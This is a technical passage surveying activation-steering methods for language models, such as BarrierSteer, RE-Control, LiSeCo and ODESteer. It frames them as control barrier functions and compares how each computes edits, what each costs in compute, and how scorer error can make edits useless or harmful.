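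Constructing a barrier function does not require the best possible controller. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) defines the value of a state as the worst violation that will occur if a given controller is used from then on. This value cannot get worse over time, because each later state has only part of the same future ahead of it. The value function of any fixed controller is therefore a barrier function, provided that the system has no randomness.

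Karnik and Bansal (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. They measure safety as 0.5 minus a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. The value of an unfinished response is the lowest safety level it will reach. If the coming levels are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the value is −0.2, even though the response ends on a positive level. RE-Control's value function would predict only the final reward.

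To make this work, Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always chooses the most probable token, which leaves only one possible continuation. With random sampling, the score would have to reflect the worst possible continuation. Language models give some probability to a huge range of tokens, so almost any opening has an offensive continuation, however unlikely. A threshold on the worst-case score would therefore reject nearly every opening. Using the average over continuations instead means accepting some risk of offensive text.

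### BarrierSteer's theorem

Tran and colleagues base BarrierSteer on the standard barrier condition, and their theorem makes no claim that activations must enter the safe set. They first merge the scores of the separate networks into one barrier:

B(a) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k e^(−κ·b_k(a))

Here κ is a positive constant, and B is a smooth approximation to the lowest score that always lies below it. For scores of 0.5, 2, −0.3 and 1, B is −0.90 when κ = 1 and −0.30 when κ = 10. If B(a) is zero or more, every network accepts the activation.

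BarrierSteer chooses a change u that satisfies ∇B(a)·u + αB(a) ≥ 0. Writing a′ for the activation after the edit, the theorem then gives

B(a′) ≥ e^(−α)·B(a)

If B(a) is positive, B(a′) is positive too, so an activation inside the merged safe set stays inside. If B(a) is negative, its shortfall below zero shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size.

The theorem depends on two local assumptions. The first is that the barriers are smooth, which the design of the networks ensures. The second is that, over a single step, the activation changes without abrupt jumps and the difference between the activations at two consecutive tokens describes its movement well. Tran and colleagues argue that the second assumption is reasonable when choosing a correction near the current activation, and point out that similar approximations have worked in diffusion models, which generate images. They do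 not prove it for language models, and consecutive tokens can have very different activations.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee is modest. In the main experiments, α is 0.01, and e^(−0.01) is about 0.99, so the theorem ensures only that a shortfall of 0.3 will shrink to 0.297 or less. These 1 per cent gains are not guaranteed to add up over a response, because each new token brings a new activation.

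Yet at this setting, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Ministral-8B fell from 51 per cent to under 1 per cent. The edits evidently help far more than the theorem guarantees, so the main evidence for BarrierSteer is its experiments.

Tran and colleagues write that an activation may still be outside the safe set after an edit, and that the method offers no worst-case guarantee. The theorem extends to the text only if the learned barriers capture the intended kind of safety. Even an activation that every network classifies as safe can lead to unsafe text, because the later layers and the choice of tokens also affect the output.

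### One language for many methods

The barrier interpretation is still useful because it gives seemingly unrelated methods a common form. A difference in means, a linear probe and a value function can each be written as a function h and a path that raises it. An engineer can then ask the same questions of each method, such as whether its gradient has a minimum length outside the safe set and whether the program uses ε. Control theory also offers existing fixes, such as aiming slightly above the threshold.

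The shared vocabulary can mislead, however, because forward invariance in one measure of time does not carry over to another. A method that keeps h from falling during an edit can still let it fall between tokens or between messages. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026), for example, measures time in conversation turns. It uses a learned barrier to filter out harmful queries in attacks that build up over several messages, and describes the result as invariant safety at each turn.

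A stronger argument for barriers is that they can be combined. Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, including fraud, hate speech and cyberattacks, and merged them with the formula for B. Without steering, 23 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's responses were harmful. That share fell to 5 per cent on average with a single barrier and to under 1 per cent with all 14. A developer who discovers a new kind of harm could add a barrier for it without retraining the others.

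The merged safe set explains little of this success, though. With K networks, B can be as much as ln(K)/κ below the lowest score. In the HarmBench tests, with four networks and κ = 100, this gap is at most 0.014. For the 14 categories, Tran and colleagues set κ to 0.01, which allows a gap of 264. An activation that scored 200 on all 14 networks would still count as outside the merged set. Nothing in BarrierSteer's training pushes the scores of safe activations far above zero, so the steered activations probably never entered that set. The direction of the edits is a more likely explanation. The gradient of B is a weighted average of the networks' gradients, and with κ this small the weights are nearly equal, so each edit pushes against all 14 kinds of harm at once.

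## Computing the edit: climbing the score or correcting below the threshold

Given a scorer, a steering program has to decide how far to move each activation. Let u be the edit, so that a + u is the steered activation. One option is to climb, which treats the score as something to increase and the length of the edit as a cost:

maximise s(a + u) − λ|u|²

Here λ is the price of moving. The alternative is to correct, which treats the threshold as a requirement and keeps the edit as short as possible:

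minimise |u|², subject to s(a + u) ≥ ε

With a linear scorer, s(a) = w·a, both programs move activations along w and differ only in how far. Climbing adds w/(2λ) to every activation. Correcting adds (ε − s(a))/|w|² times w to activations that score below ε and leaves the rest unchanged. The developer therefore sets the size of the edit when climbing and the minimum score when correcting, and the other quantity varies with the activation.

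RE-Control computes its edit by climbing the score, and its program contains no threshold ε. The threshold in h(a) = s(a) − ε comes from Zhao and colleagues, who described RE-Control in these terms two years after its release.

### Climbing for a fixed number of steps

Kong and colleagues state their goal as a high expected reward minus λ times the squared length of the edits, but their program never computes the penalty. At each new token it starts from u = 0 and repeats

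u ← u + η∇V(a + u)

a fixed number of times, where η is the step size. Small steps and few repeats keep the edit short, which Kong and colleagues call implicit regularisation. They used 30 updates with a step size of 0.5 for Vicuna-7B, and 200 updates with a step size of 0.2 for Falcon-7B. They picked these settings on 1,000 prompts held out from training, by adding up the average reward and two measures of text quality, coherence and diversity.

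With a linear scorer, n updates add nηw to the activation, the same edit the penalised program makes when λ = 1/(2nη). The Vicuna settings therefore correspond to λ = 1/30 and the Falcon settings to λ = 1/80.

The match no longer holds when the slope changes during the climb. Suppose the scorer multiplies two numbers, the activation starts at (1, 2), the threshold is 2.5 and the step size is 0.1. The first update raises the score from 2 to 2.52, which is above the threshold. This scorer gets steeper as the numbers grow, so each update is longer than the last, and after 30 updates the activation is near (26, 26) with a score of about 685. An explicit penalty with λ = 1 would have stopped the climb at a score of about 8.9, where the added penalty for moving further outweighs the gain in score.

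RE-Control's step also depends on the units of the reward. If a reward model's scores were ten times larger, an equally accurate scorer's gradient would be ten times larger too, and the first update would move the activation ten times as far. Settings therefore transfer badly. Karnik and Bansal tuned RE-Control for five models, using layer 20 and a reward based on offensiveness. The step size multiplied by the number of updates was 20 for Ministral-8B and 2,000 for Llama-2-7B. For Falcon-7B it was 160, four times the figure Kong and colleagues used at the last layer.

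ODESteer avoids the problem of units by dividing the gradient by its length:

a ← a + (T/10)·∇h(a)/|∇h(a)|

The program repeats this ten times. For Llama-3.1-8B, T is between 4 and 6, slightly higher than for Mistral-7B. Normalising prevents very long steps where the score is steep, but it also prevents the steps from shrinking near a peak, so ODESteer can overshoot.

Splitting ODESteer's edit into ten steps improved its results only slightly. Zhao and colleagues compared the ten-step method with a single-step version and with a linear probe, which always steers in the same direction. They scored each on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. For Mistral-7B, the linear probe scored 46.4 per cent, the single step 58.1 per cent and the ten steps 59.9 per cent. Across the three models in the comparison, going from the linear probe to one nonlinear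 step gained between 6 and 12 points, and the other nine steps added between 1 and 2. Most of the improvement came from choosing a direction to suit each activation rather than from adjusting the direction during the edit.

The two methods also edit different layers. RE-Control edits the last layer, so its edit can influence the rest of the answer only through the choice of the next token. ODESteer edits a layer near the middle, between 14 and 16 for these three models, so its edit also changes the keys and values that the remaining layers store for later tokens.

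Adding a threshold check to either program would be easy. If RE-Control's loop stopped as soon as V(a + u) reached ε, the multiplying scorer would need one update instead of 30, and activations that already scored at least ε would need none. The loop would then compute a correction, though not always the shortest one, because gradient ascent can follow a curved path to the boundary.

### Moving to the nearest acceptable activation

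With a linear probe, the shortest correction has an exact formula. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use probes that estimate an attribute such as toxicity. The estimated probability is σ(w·a), where σ is the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the developer allows a probability of at most p, the program leaves every activation within that limit alone. To any other activation it adds

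u = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·a)/|w|² · w

The logarithm converts p back to the scale of w·a. Suppose w = (3, 4) and the activation is (1, 0.5). Then w·a = 5, and the probe estimates a 99 per cent chance of toxicity. For p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the edit is −5/25 times (3, 4), or (−0.6, −0.8). The steered activation is (0.4, −0.3), where w·a = 0 and the estimated probability is 0.5. The edit has length 1, and no shorter edit would meet the limit. A stricter limit of p = 0.1 needs an edit of length 1.44.

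The threshold determines both which activations the program edits and how far it moves them. A developer can also set a lower limit or a range, and the same formula will raise an attribute that is too low.

LiSeCo usually edits several layers, and each edit changes what the later layers receive. Cheng and Amo Alonso first posed the problem of finding the smallest total edit across all the edited layers. That problem has no closed-form solution, so they solve each layer separately. Every edited layer still ends up within its limit, but the total edit may be larger than necessary.

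Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, keep the connection between layers by approximating each layer as a linear function. Their score is v·a, where v is the difference in means scaled to length one, and they aim for a target value, β, instead of a limit. The shortest edit that reaches the target is

u = (β − v·a)·v

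If the target is 3, this subtracts 2v when the score is 5 and adds 2v when the score is 1. Skifstad and colleagues then replace the final v with Kv, where K is a matrix that adjusts the edit for what later layers will do to it. They compute K with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering that balances closeness to the target against the size of the edits. The edited score therefore may not equal the target β at any one layer, but they derive limits on how far it can miss.

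Steering with a nonlinear scorer can also aim for a target score. If RE-Control minimised (V(a + u) − τ)² instead of maximising V, its steps would shrink as the score approached the target τ and reverse if the score went past it. However, the text may not match the target even when the score does. LiSeCo can aim for a single value by setting its upper and lower limits equal, but Cheng and Amo Alonso warn that errors in the probe make it impossible to guarantee that the text will match that value.

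### Many boundaries at once

SaP, the method introduced in Chen, As and Krause's *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), also looks for the nearest acceptable activation, but with many limits. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes its safe set as all activations for which

φ_k·g(a) ≤ ξ_k, for every k from 1 to K

The function g computes learned features from the activation, and each pair φ_k and ξ_k defines a flat boundary in the space of those features. Together the boundaries enclose a polytope, a solid with flat faces. SaP learns the limits ξ_k along with its other parameters, so the developer does not have to choose them.

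When an activation violates any limit, the program searches for the closest activation that satisfies them all. A single formula no longer gives this point, because it may lie on one face or on a corner where several faces meet, and the program also has to find an activation whose features fall there. SaP therefore uses gradient descent at each token that needs an edit. When Tran and colleagues timed SaP against BarrierSteer, they ran this search with 100 steps and with one. Stopping early can leave the activation outside the safe set.

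The nearest acceptable activation lies exactly on the boundary, so even a perfect search leaves no margin. With an accurate value function, a response that has only just reached ε may well drop below it at the next token. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to filters based on barrier functions, which let the text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold and so leave little room for modelling errors. Their filter maintains a set distance from the threshold. They prove that it restores this distance exponentially, and they calculate how large a disturbance it can absorb. The proof applies only if generation starts from a suitable state and the model and classifier meet certain technical conditions. With LiSeCo, a developer can get a simple version of the same buffer by setting p = 0.1 when the real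 limit is 0.5.

### Editing before the text goes wrong

The methods described so far check the current score. Karnik and Bansal's BRT-Align instead forecasts the lowest safety level that the response will reach, so it can act while the text is still harmless. One of its two versions, which trains the forecast backwards from later tokens to earlier ones, warned of offensive text 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average.

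If V(a) is above ε, the program does nothing. Otherwise it samples random changes no longer than a radius R and applies the one with the highest V. In theory, a V(a) of zero or less means that unsafe text is inevitable without an edit. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.3, and those above zero start the edits slightly earlier.

BRT-Align therefore combines correcting and climbing. It edits only once the score falls to ε, but then takes the best change it can find within the radius, even if a much smaller one would have been enough. Karnik and Bansal describe their edits as minimal, but some of the radii allow an edit to be longer than the activation it changes. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose R = 100, although the longest activation they measured at that layer had a length of 80. For Falcon-7B the radius was 120 and the longest activation 117.5. Llama-2-7B had the same radius of 120 but activations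 up to 3,024 long, so its edits were small by comparison.

Random sampling may be one reason the radii are so large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. A random change of length 120 to an activation with 4,096 numbers typically moves it only about 120/√4096, or 1.9 units, along the gradient. Choosing the best of several samples improves on this, but if the slope is fairly constant, a gradient step a few units long would raise the score as much and disturb the activation far less. Sampling does avoid computing gradients. A compromise would be to keep the forecast as the trigger, then take gradient steps until the score is slightly above ε.

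### BarrierSteer's correction

BarrierSteer takes into account how the activation has moved since the previous token, as well as where it is now. Let a_t be the new activation and a_{t−1} the previous one, so that the movement is u₀ = a_t − a_{t−1}. The program looks for the movement u closest to u₀ that satisfies the barrier condition for every network:

minimise |u − u₀|², subject to ∇b_k(a_t)·u + αb_k(a_t) ≥ 0 for every k

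The steered activation is a_{t−1} + u. Finding u is a quadratic program, because it means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints. Solving it at each token is slow when u has thousands of entries, so Tran and colleagues usually merge the networks into the single barrier B first. They call this Log-Sum-Exp merging, after the operations in the formula for B. They also tried keeping only the two constraints with the worst violations.

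The constant κ in that formula determines which networks influence the direction of the edit. If four networks return 0.5, 2, −0.3 and 1, the one at −0.3 gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight in the merged gradient when κ = 10. When κ = 1 it gets 55 per cent, and the rest goes towards raising scores that are already positive.

With a single constraint, the quadratic program has an exact solution:

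u* = u₀ + max(0, −(∇b·u₀ + αb))/|∇b|² · ∇b

where b and its gradient are taken at the new activation. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the barrier is b = 2x − 1, with gradient (2, 0). The previous activation was (0.5, 0), exactly on the boundary, and the new one is (0, 1), where b = −1. The movement u₀ is (−0.5, 1). With α = 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

- The movement changes the barrier value by ∇b·u₀ = 2 × (−0.5) = −1.
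- Adding αb = −0.5 gives −1.5, so the movement falls short of the condition by 1.5.
- Dividing 1.5 by |∇b|² = 4 gives 0.375, and multiplying by (2, 0) gives a correction of (0.75, 0).
- The corrected movement is u* = (−0.5, 1) + (0.75, 0) = (0.25, 1).

The steered activation is (0.75, 1), where b = 0.5. The second number has no effect on the barrier, so the edit leaves it at 1.

For any linear barrier, the score after a correction is

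b(edited) = b(a_{t−1}) − αb(a_t)

This equation shows what α does. The table applies the equation to four cases, first with α = 0.01, as in Tran and colleagues' main experiments, and then with the larger α from the example.

| Score at previous token | Score at new token | After edit, α = 0.01 | After edit, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.01 | 2.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.99 | −0.5 |
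| −3 | −1 | −1 (no edit) | −1 (no edit) |

When α is small, the edit mostly restores the previous token's score. If a response was well inside the safe set and suddenly drops out, the edit returns it to almost exactly its earlier score, which is further than it needs to go to reach the boundary. If a response has been unsafe from its first token, its score improves by only about 1 per cent per token. In the last row the score is still negative, but it is rising fast enough to satisfy the condition, so the program doesn't change the activation.

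This may help explain why BarrierSteer blocks so many attacks even though its theorem guarantees little. The 1 per cent improvement applies to responses that are already outside the safe set, whereas the edit can fully reverse a sudden drop. The equation is only approximate for BarrierSteer's real networks, because their boundaries are curved.

On its own, the formula would also edit some safe activations. For example, a drop in the score from 2 to 0.5 would be too fast to satisfy the barrier condition. Tran and colleagues apply a correction only when at least one network's score is below zero, so they would not correct for this drop.

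In another test, BarrierSteer's networks still decided which activations to edit, but the program either added a fixed difference-in-means vector or removed the activation's component along a fixed direction. Both versions stopped far fewer attacks than BarrierSteer, so the direction and size of the correction evidently matter as well as the choice of which activations to edit.

### Controlling the tokens or the prompt instead

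Miyaoka and Inoue's filter uses the barrier to rule out tokens and does not change the activations. Suppose the text so far has a barrier value of 0.4 and each new token must preserve at least half of it. The program blocks every candidate that would bring the value below 0.2, then samples from the rest.

An activation edit happens before the program samples a token, and an unlucky sample can undo it. This kind of filter avoids that problem by checking the text that each candidate token would produce, so the score stays positive whichever permitted token the program samples. This works only while at least one candidate passes, and the filter cannot supply a good continuation to which the model assigns very low probability. It also has to score many candidate texts at every token.

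*Deep learning from a control vantage point* describes another approach, which steers the model through one extra token added to the start of every prompt. Its main theoretical result is that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a valid barrier function for almost any setting of the model's weights. This means that a suitable change to the extra token can nearly always keep the classifier's score on the right side of the threshold.

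### Which edit to use

Climbing uses only the gradient of the score, while correcting also uses its level. A scorer trained only on preference pairs has no fixed scale, so a developer can use it for climbing straight away but has to calibrate it before using it for correcting.

Correcting below the threshold is the better choice for preventing harmfulText. Most requests to a typical assistant are harmless, and editing those responses could make them worse for no benefit. The boundary is also meaningful, since the scorer learned it from safe and unsafe examples. LiSeCo's formula is the natural starting point if a linear probe separates safe and unsafe text well, and BarrierSteer's is if the boundary is curved or there are several kinds of harm. A harmful response that scores above the threshold gets no edit, so the threshold should be strict enough to catch borderline cases.

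Helpfulness has no such boundary, since almost any answer could be a little more helpful. A short climb makes sense for it, preferably with normalised steps, so that the strength setting is a distance that a developer can compare with the length of a typical activation. It still helps to stop the climb once it reaches a high score, such as one that only the best tenth of unsteered answers reach, because the scorer had few training examples above that score and over-optimisation becomes more likely.

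Aiming for a target score suits qualities that can be overdone, such as formality or enthusiasm. Climbing the formality score would keep making a polite answer more formal, and correcting only scores below a threshold would not change an answer that was already too formal.

Filtering tokens is worth the extra computation when a rule must hold throughout the text and a program can check it reliably at every token, as with a list of banned words. If a quality depends on how the sentence ends, an unfinished answer is as hard to assess with a filter as with a scorer, and the filter has to run on every candidate.

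## What the scoring model costs

Zhao and colleagues object that output optimisation usually takes more resources than input reading, because it needs an extra scoring model. A developer must first collect data and train that model, and using it then adds computing time at every token the steered model writes.

### Before steering starts

Producing RE-Control's training data takes a lot of computation because it requires running two large models. The language model answers about 161,000 prompts, generating up to 20.6 million tokens, and the reward model then processes them all. Kong and colleagues do not say how long this took, but the time needed to generate the answers can be estimated from their tests. Without steering, Vicuna-7B needed 0.60 hours to answer the test prompts on Nvidia's A100 chips. If that time covers all 8,550 prompts in the test set, answering the training prompts would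 take about 11 hours at the same speed.

The activations also take up storage. Each Vicuna activation has 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so 20.6 million activations take up about 170 gigabytes.

The scorer for Vicuna has about 34 million weights, half a per cent as many as the language model. Training it still takes a lot of arithmetic, because Kong and colleagues made 100 passes through the data. Each pass needs about six operations per weight for every activation, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. The total is about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, compared with about 3 × 10¹⁷ for generating the responses. Training may well finish sooner than generating the responses, though, because a chip can process hundreds of stored activations at once but has to generate each response one token at a time.

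Other scorers need less data. Tran and colleagues trained BarrierSteer on about an eighth as many activations per language model. However, they also used a 13-billion-parameter classifier to label the responses, and several of their nine attack methods run the language model many times to find each prompt. ODESteer needs much less setup. For helpfulness, it uses one activation from each of 20,000 existing texts, and nobody has to generate or score any new text. The activations take up about 160 megabytes in total.

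The set-up time matters less the more the steered model will write. RE-Control added a quarter of an hour to the Vicuna test. At that rate, the extra time spent on steering would exceed the 11 hours of sampling after about 390,000 responses. A research project may never need that many, but a popular chatbot could generate them within a day. A second scorer for the same language model would also take less time to set up than the first, because the developer could reuse the stored responses and activations and would need only new rewards and another round of training.

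### Counting operations per token

A neural network needs about two operations per weight to compute its output, one multiplication and one addition. Finding the gradient with respect to the activation takes about two more, so each RE-Control update takes about four operations per scorer weight. The language model doesn't need a gradient, so one with seven billion weights uses about 14 billion operations per token.

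The table compares this estimate with the times Kong and colleagues measured in 2024. Falcon's scorer is smaller than Vicuna's because it has two layers instead of three.

| | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the scorer | 34 million | 19 million |
| Updates per token | 30 | 200 |
| Operations for steering, per token | 4 billion | 15 billion |
| Operations for the language model, per token | 14 billion | 14 billion |
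| Expected increase in time | 29% | 106% |
| Measured time without steering | 0.60 hours | 0.67 hours |
| Measured time with RE-Control | 0.85 hours | 1.93 hours |
| Measured increase in time | 42% | 188% |

The estimated order is correct, but steering took longer than estimated for both models, possibly because the steered answers were longer. In one published example, the unsteered answer stops after "It is not", while the steered answer continues for a full paragraph. Adding a fixed steering vector cannot save any work, yet Falcon finished sooner with one (0.56 hours) than with no steering, so differences of a tenth of an hour in these results mean little.

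Answer length can't explain all of Falcon's increase, however. A rough calculation suggests that each update also took longer on Falcon than on Vicuna. Kong and colleagues ran Vicuna on 30 prompts at a time. If every answer had 128 tokens, the test took about 36,500 rounds, each adding one token to all 30 answers. The extra 900 seconds then come to 25 milliseconds per round, or 0.8 milliseconds per update. The same calculation for Falcon, which ran on 60 prompts at a time, gives 1.2 milliseconds per update, even though its scorer is only about half as large.

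At full speed, an A100 could do the arithmetic for either update in less than 0.02 milliseconds. Most of the time is probably overhead, such as fetching weights from memory and starting many small calculations one after another. Each update has to wait for the one before it, so the program incurs this overhead 30 or 200 times per token. A somewhat larger scorer would add little time, but doubling the number of updates would roughly double the time they take.

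### Tokens per second in 2026

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from that year's research code and older models. Zhao and colleagues published newer measurements in 2026, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA. They measured speed in tokens per second, so longer answers do not make a method look slower.

| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Loss of speed |
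|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 117.7 | 116.3 | 114.8 | none |
| Difference in means | 117.5 | 115.8 | 114.6 | under 0.5% |
| MiMiC | 105.6 | 109.7 | 108.7 | 5–10% |
| ODESteer | 107.4 | 105.9 | 106.8 | 7–9% |
| RE-Control | 98.0 | 101.1 | 99.9 | 13–17% |
| TruthFlow | 62.5 | 62.1 | 62.3 | 46–47% |

Steering without a scoring model is not always faster. RE-Control is slower than ODESteer, as Zhao and colleagues' objection would suggest, but the slowest method in the table, TruthFlow, has no scorer. It uses a neural network to generate a new steering vector for each activation, which nearly halves the speed. MiMiC also has no scorer and applies the same linear formula to every activation, but it was slightly slower than ODESteer on Falcon-7B.

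RE-Control added between 1.3 and 1.7 milliseconds per token, and ODESteer added 0.7 or 0.8. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many updates RE-Control made in this test. At the speed estimated from the 2024 results, 1.7 milliseconds would be enough for only about two updates. Either they used far fewer updates than Kong and colleagues, or their code and hardware were much faster. The 13 to 17 per cent loss is therefore a poor guide to how much 30 or 200 updates would slow generation today.

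ODESteer could run faster by taking one long step instead of its usual ten, a change that lowers its TruthfulQA scores by less than two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tried fourth-order Runge–Kutta, a more accurate numerical method that computes four gradients per step instead of one. It improved the TruthfulQA scores by at most 0.6 percentage points, so they kept the simpler method.

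### Formulas and searches

Comparing BarrierSteer with SaP shows how much the method of computing an edit can affect speed when the scorers are about the same size. For Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer's four networks have 23.6 million weights in total, and SaP's scorer has 25.7 million. Tran and colleagues timed both on a single Nvidia H200, generating one response at a time and counting only the tokens that needed an edit.

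| Method | Milliseconds per edited token |
|---|---|
| BarrierSteer, networks merged into one barrier | 2.40 |
| BarrierSteer, two worst violations only | 29.45 |
| BarrierSteer, full quadratic program | 33.77 |
| SaP, 1 gradient step | 139.97 |
| SaP, 100 gradient steps | 190.67 |

The merged version of BarrierSteer, which uses a formula instead of a search, is 79 times faster than SaP with its usual 100 steps.

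The number of steps explains only part of the difference. Cutting SaP's search from 100 steps to one saves 51 milliseconds, or about half a millisecond per step, and leaves 140 milliseconds. Most of SaP's time therefore doesn't depend on the length of the search. A formula is not always fast either. The version of BarrierSteer that keeps the two worst violations uses one but takes 12 times as long as the merged version.

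These figures are higher than the average time added per token, because many tokens need no edit. If the program edited one token in 20, the merged version of BarrierSteer would add an average of 0.12 milliseconds per token and SaP would add 9.5. With both methods, checking whether each token needs an edit adds a little more time.

### Scoring candidate tokens

Any of these edits takes much less computation than controlled decoding, which uses a score to choose between tokens. In 2024, Kong and colleagues tested two versions of controlled decoding, each with ten candidates for every new token.

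The first version had a seven-billion-parameter reward model score the text that each candidate would produce. It took 47 hours on the Vicuna test, while RE-Control took 0.85 hours. The reward model also added at least 14 gigabytes of weights to memory, whereas RE-Control's scorer takes up about 67 megabytes. Kong and colleagues could not run this version with Falcon because the reward model and Falcon divide text into tokens differently.

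The second version used the same small scorer as RE-Control, yet it took 32 hours with Vicuna and 48 with Falcon. This scorer takes the language model's activations as input, so the model has to process each candidate before it can be scored. Ten candidates require ten extra passes through the language model, or about 140 billion operations per token, while RE-Control's 30 updates need 4 billion. These passes would make generation about 11 times slower than normal, but the measured slowdown with Vicuna was 54 times, so inefficient code probably also contributed.

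Kong and colleagues describe controlled decoding as 20 times slower than RE-Control, but in their own results it is between 25 and 56 times slower.

RE-Control takes noticeably more compute than adding a fixed vector, but only a small fraction of the compute needed to score ten candidates per token. Fine-tuning requires compute for training but normally adds none for each token generated. Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with two kinds of fine-tuning but gave no training times, so their results do not show how much text a model would have to write before fine-tuning took less compute overall.

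### Larger models

The timings so far come from models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, which are small by the standards of 2026. A scorer's share of the computation should shrink as the language model grows, because larger language models usually have more layers as well as longer activations, and only the longer activations make the scorer bigger. Llama-3.1-70B's activations have 8,192 numbers, so a three-layer scorer of the same shape as Vicuna's would have about 134 million weights. Thirty updates would take 16 billion operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the language model. The expected increase in time falls from 29 per cent to about 12 per cent. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, and for those the scorer's share would shrink less.

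Skifstad and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B without a learned scorer. They criticise value functions for taking a lot of compute to train and for slowing down generation. Their method avoids both problems by computing its matrices, K, in advance, but it needs more memory. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, and one matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers for each layer adds up to about 11 gigabytes. They list this as a limitation and suggest compressing the matrices. There may be a simpler solution for a single goal. Their edit uses K only in the product Kv, and both K and v stay fixed during steering, so a developer could compute the product in advance and store one vector per layer, which would take only a few megabytes.

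### Spending less on each token

The threshold can reduce the computation needed by a method like RE-Control, because activations that already score at least ε need no updates. Checking one of Vicuna's activations takes about 0.07 billion operations. If one token in ten scored below ε and needed five updates, steering would take an average of about 0.13 billion operations per token instead of 4 billion.

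The time saving would be smaller on a busy server, which writes many responses at once. If each of 30 responses has a one-in-ten chance of needing an edit, at least one will need it in about 96 per cent of rounds. In a simple implementation, the other responses must wait for that edit to finish. The server could then rarely use the threshold to skip the updates altogether, but the wait would last five updates rather than 30.

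## How scorer error makes edits useless or harmful

Let s*(a) be the true quality of an activation a, meaning the average quality of the text the model would produce by continuing from a. Nobody can compute s*, so developers train a scorer s to estimate it. Whether an edit that raises s also raises s* can depend less on the size of the scorer's error than on how that error varies between activations. Edits that raise s can still raise s* when the scorer is wrong by the same amount everywhere, but they can lower s* even when the scorer is right on every test example.

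### Errors in the level of the score

Suppose the scorer is never wrong by more than δ at any activation that an edit can reach:

|s(a) − s*(a)| ≤ δ

A developer who wants a true quality of at least ε can then raise the threshold to ε + δ. Every activation that the program accepts satisfies

s*(a) ≥ s(a) − δ ≥ (ε + δ) − δ = ε

With ε = 2.5 and δ = 0.5, the threshold becomes 3. But the program then rejects some good activations. One with a true quality of 3.4 may score only 2.9 and get an edit it doesn't need. An activation is sure to pass only if its true quality is at least ε + 2δ, or 3.5.

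Control engineers use this margin with learned barrier functions. Xu and Alrifaee (2024), in *Learning-Based Control Barrier Function with Provably Safe Guarantees*, trained a small neural network to estimate the gap between two car-like robots, each 8 centimetres wide. They compared the network with an exact calculation at 100,000 random inputs, found a largest error of 1.28 centimetres, and subtracted that amount from the network's output. The test was practical because the input has only three numbers, two for relative position and one for heading. The controller uses the network only when the other robot is close enough, and otherwise switches to a simpler distance formula.

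Even 100,000 random inputs can miss the one with the largest error. *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) describes a stricter method that measures the error at a finite number of points, then uses limits on how fast the functions can change to bound the error between those points. If s changes by at most L per unit of distance and s* by at most L*, the error at a distance r from a tested activation is at most the error measured there plus (L + L*)r.

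Neither approach works for activations. A grid with ten values for each number has 1,000 points for three numbers and 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ for 4,096. A developer can work out a value for L from the scorer's weights, but nobody knows L*, which could be large because a small edit can reverse the meaning of an answer. Xu and Alrifaee also had an exact formula to check against, whereas each check of s* requires several finished responses and someone to judge them.

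A developer can measure the scorer's error on held-out activations, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. That source is usually unsteered text, but the inequality has to hold at the edited activation, which the edit is meant to move somewhere else. A largest error of 0.5 on the held-out examples therefore does not give a value for δ.

Much of the control research on estimation error deals with machines whose barrier function is known but whose state is only estimated. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) and *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) are two examples. In steering, the activation is known exactly, but the barrier function may be wrong. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) is closer to this problem. It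 addresses learning errors that can invalidate a learned barrier by defining a weaker property, error-to-state safety, that allows for them. But its analysis uses a number for the size of the error, which a steering developer does not have.

A constant error affects only methods that depend on the score's level. Suppose the learned score s is 3 points higher than the true score s* everywhere. A program that corrects activations below a threshold will then accept some whose true score is up to three points below the threshold. A program that climbs the score uses only the gradient, so the error doesn't affect it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best of several finished outputs, since a constant error doesn't change their ranking.

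### Errors in the direction of the edit

A small step of size η along the scorer's gradient changes the true quality by about

η·∇s*(a)·∇s(a)

The step helps when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, is useless when they are perpendicular, and does harm when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The score rises by about η|∇s(a)|² in all three cases, so a developer cannot tell which case applies by watching the score.

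Suppose each activation has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the true quality s* equals a₁. In all the training data the two numbers happen to be equal, as in (1, 1) or (3, 3). A scorer could then use either number, or any weighted sum of the two whose weights add up to one, without making errors on this data. The table shows the result of taking a step of length one along each scorer's gradient.

| Scorer | Error on the data | Change in score | Change in true quality |
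|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.1a₁ + 0.9a₂ | 0 | +0.91 | +0.11 |
| a₂ | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
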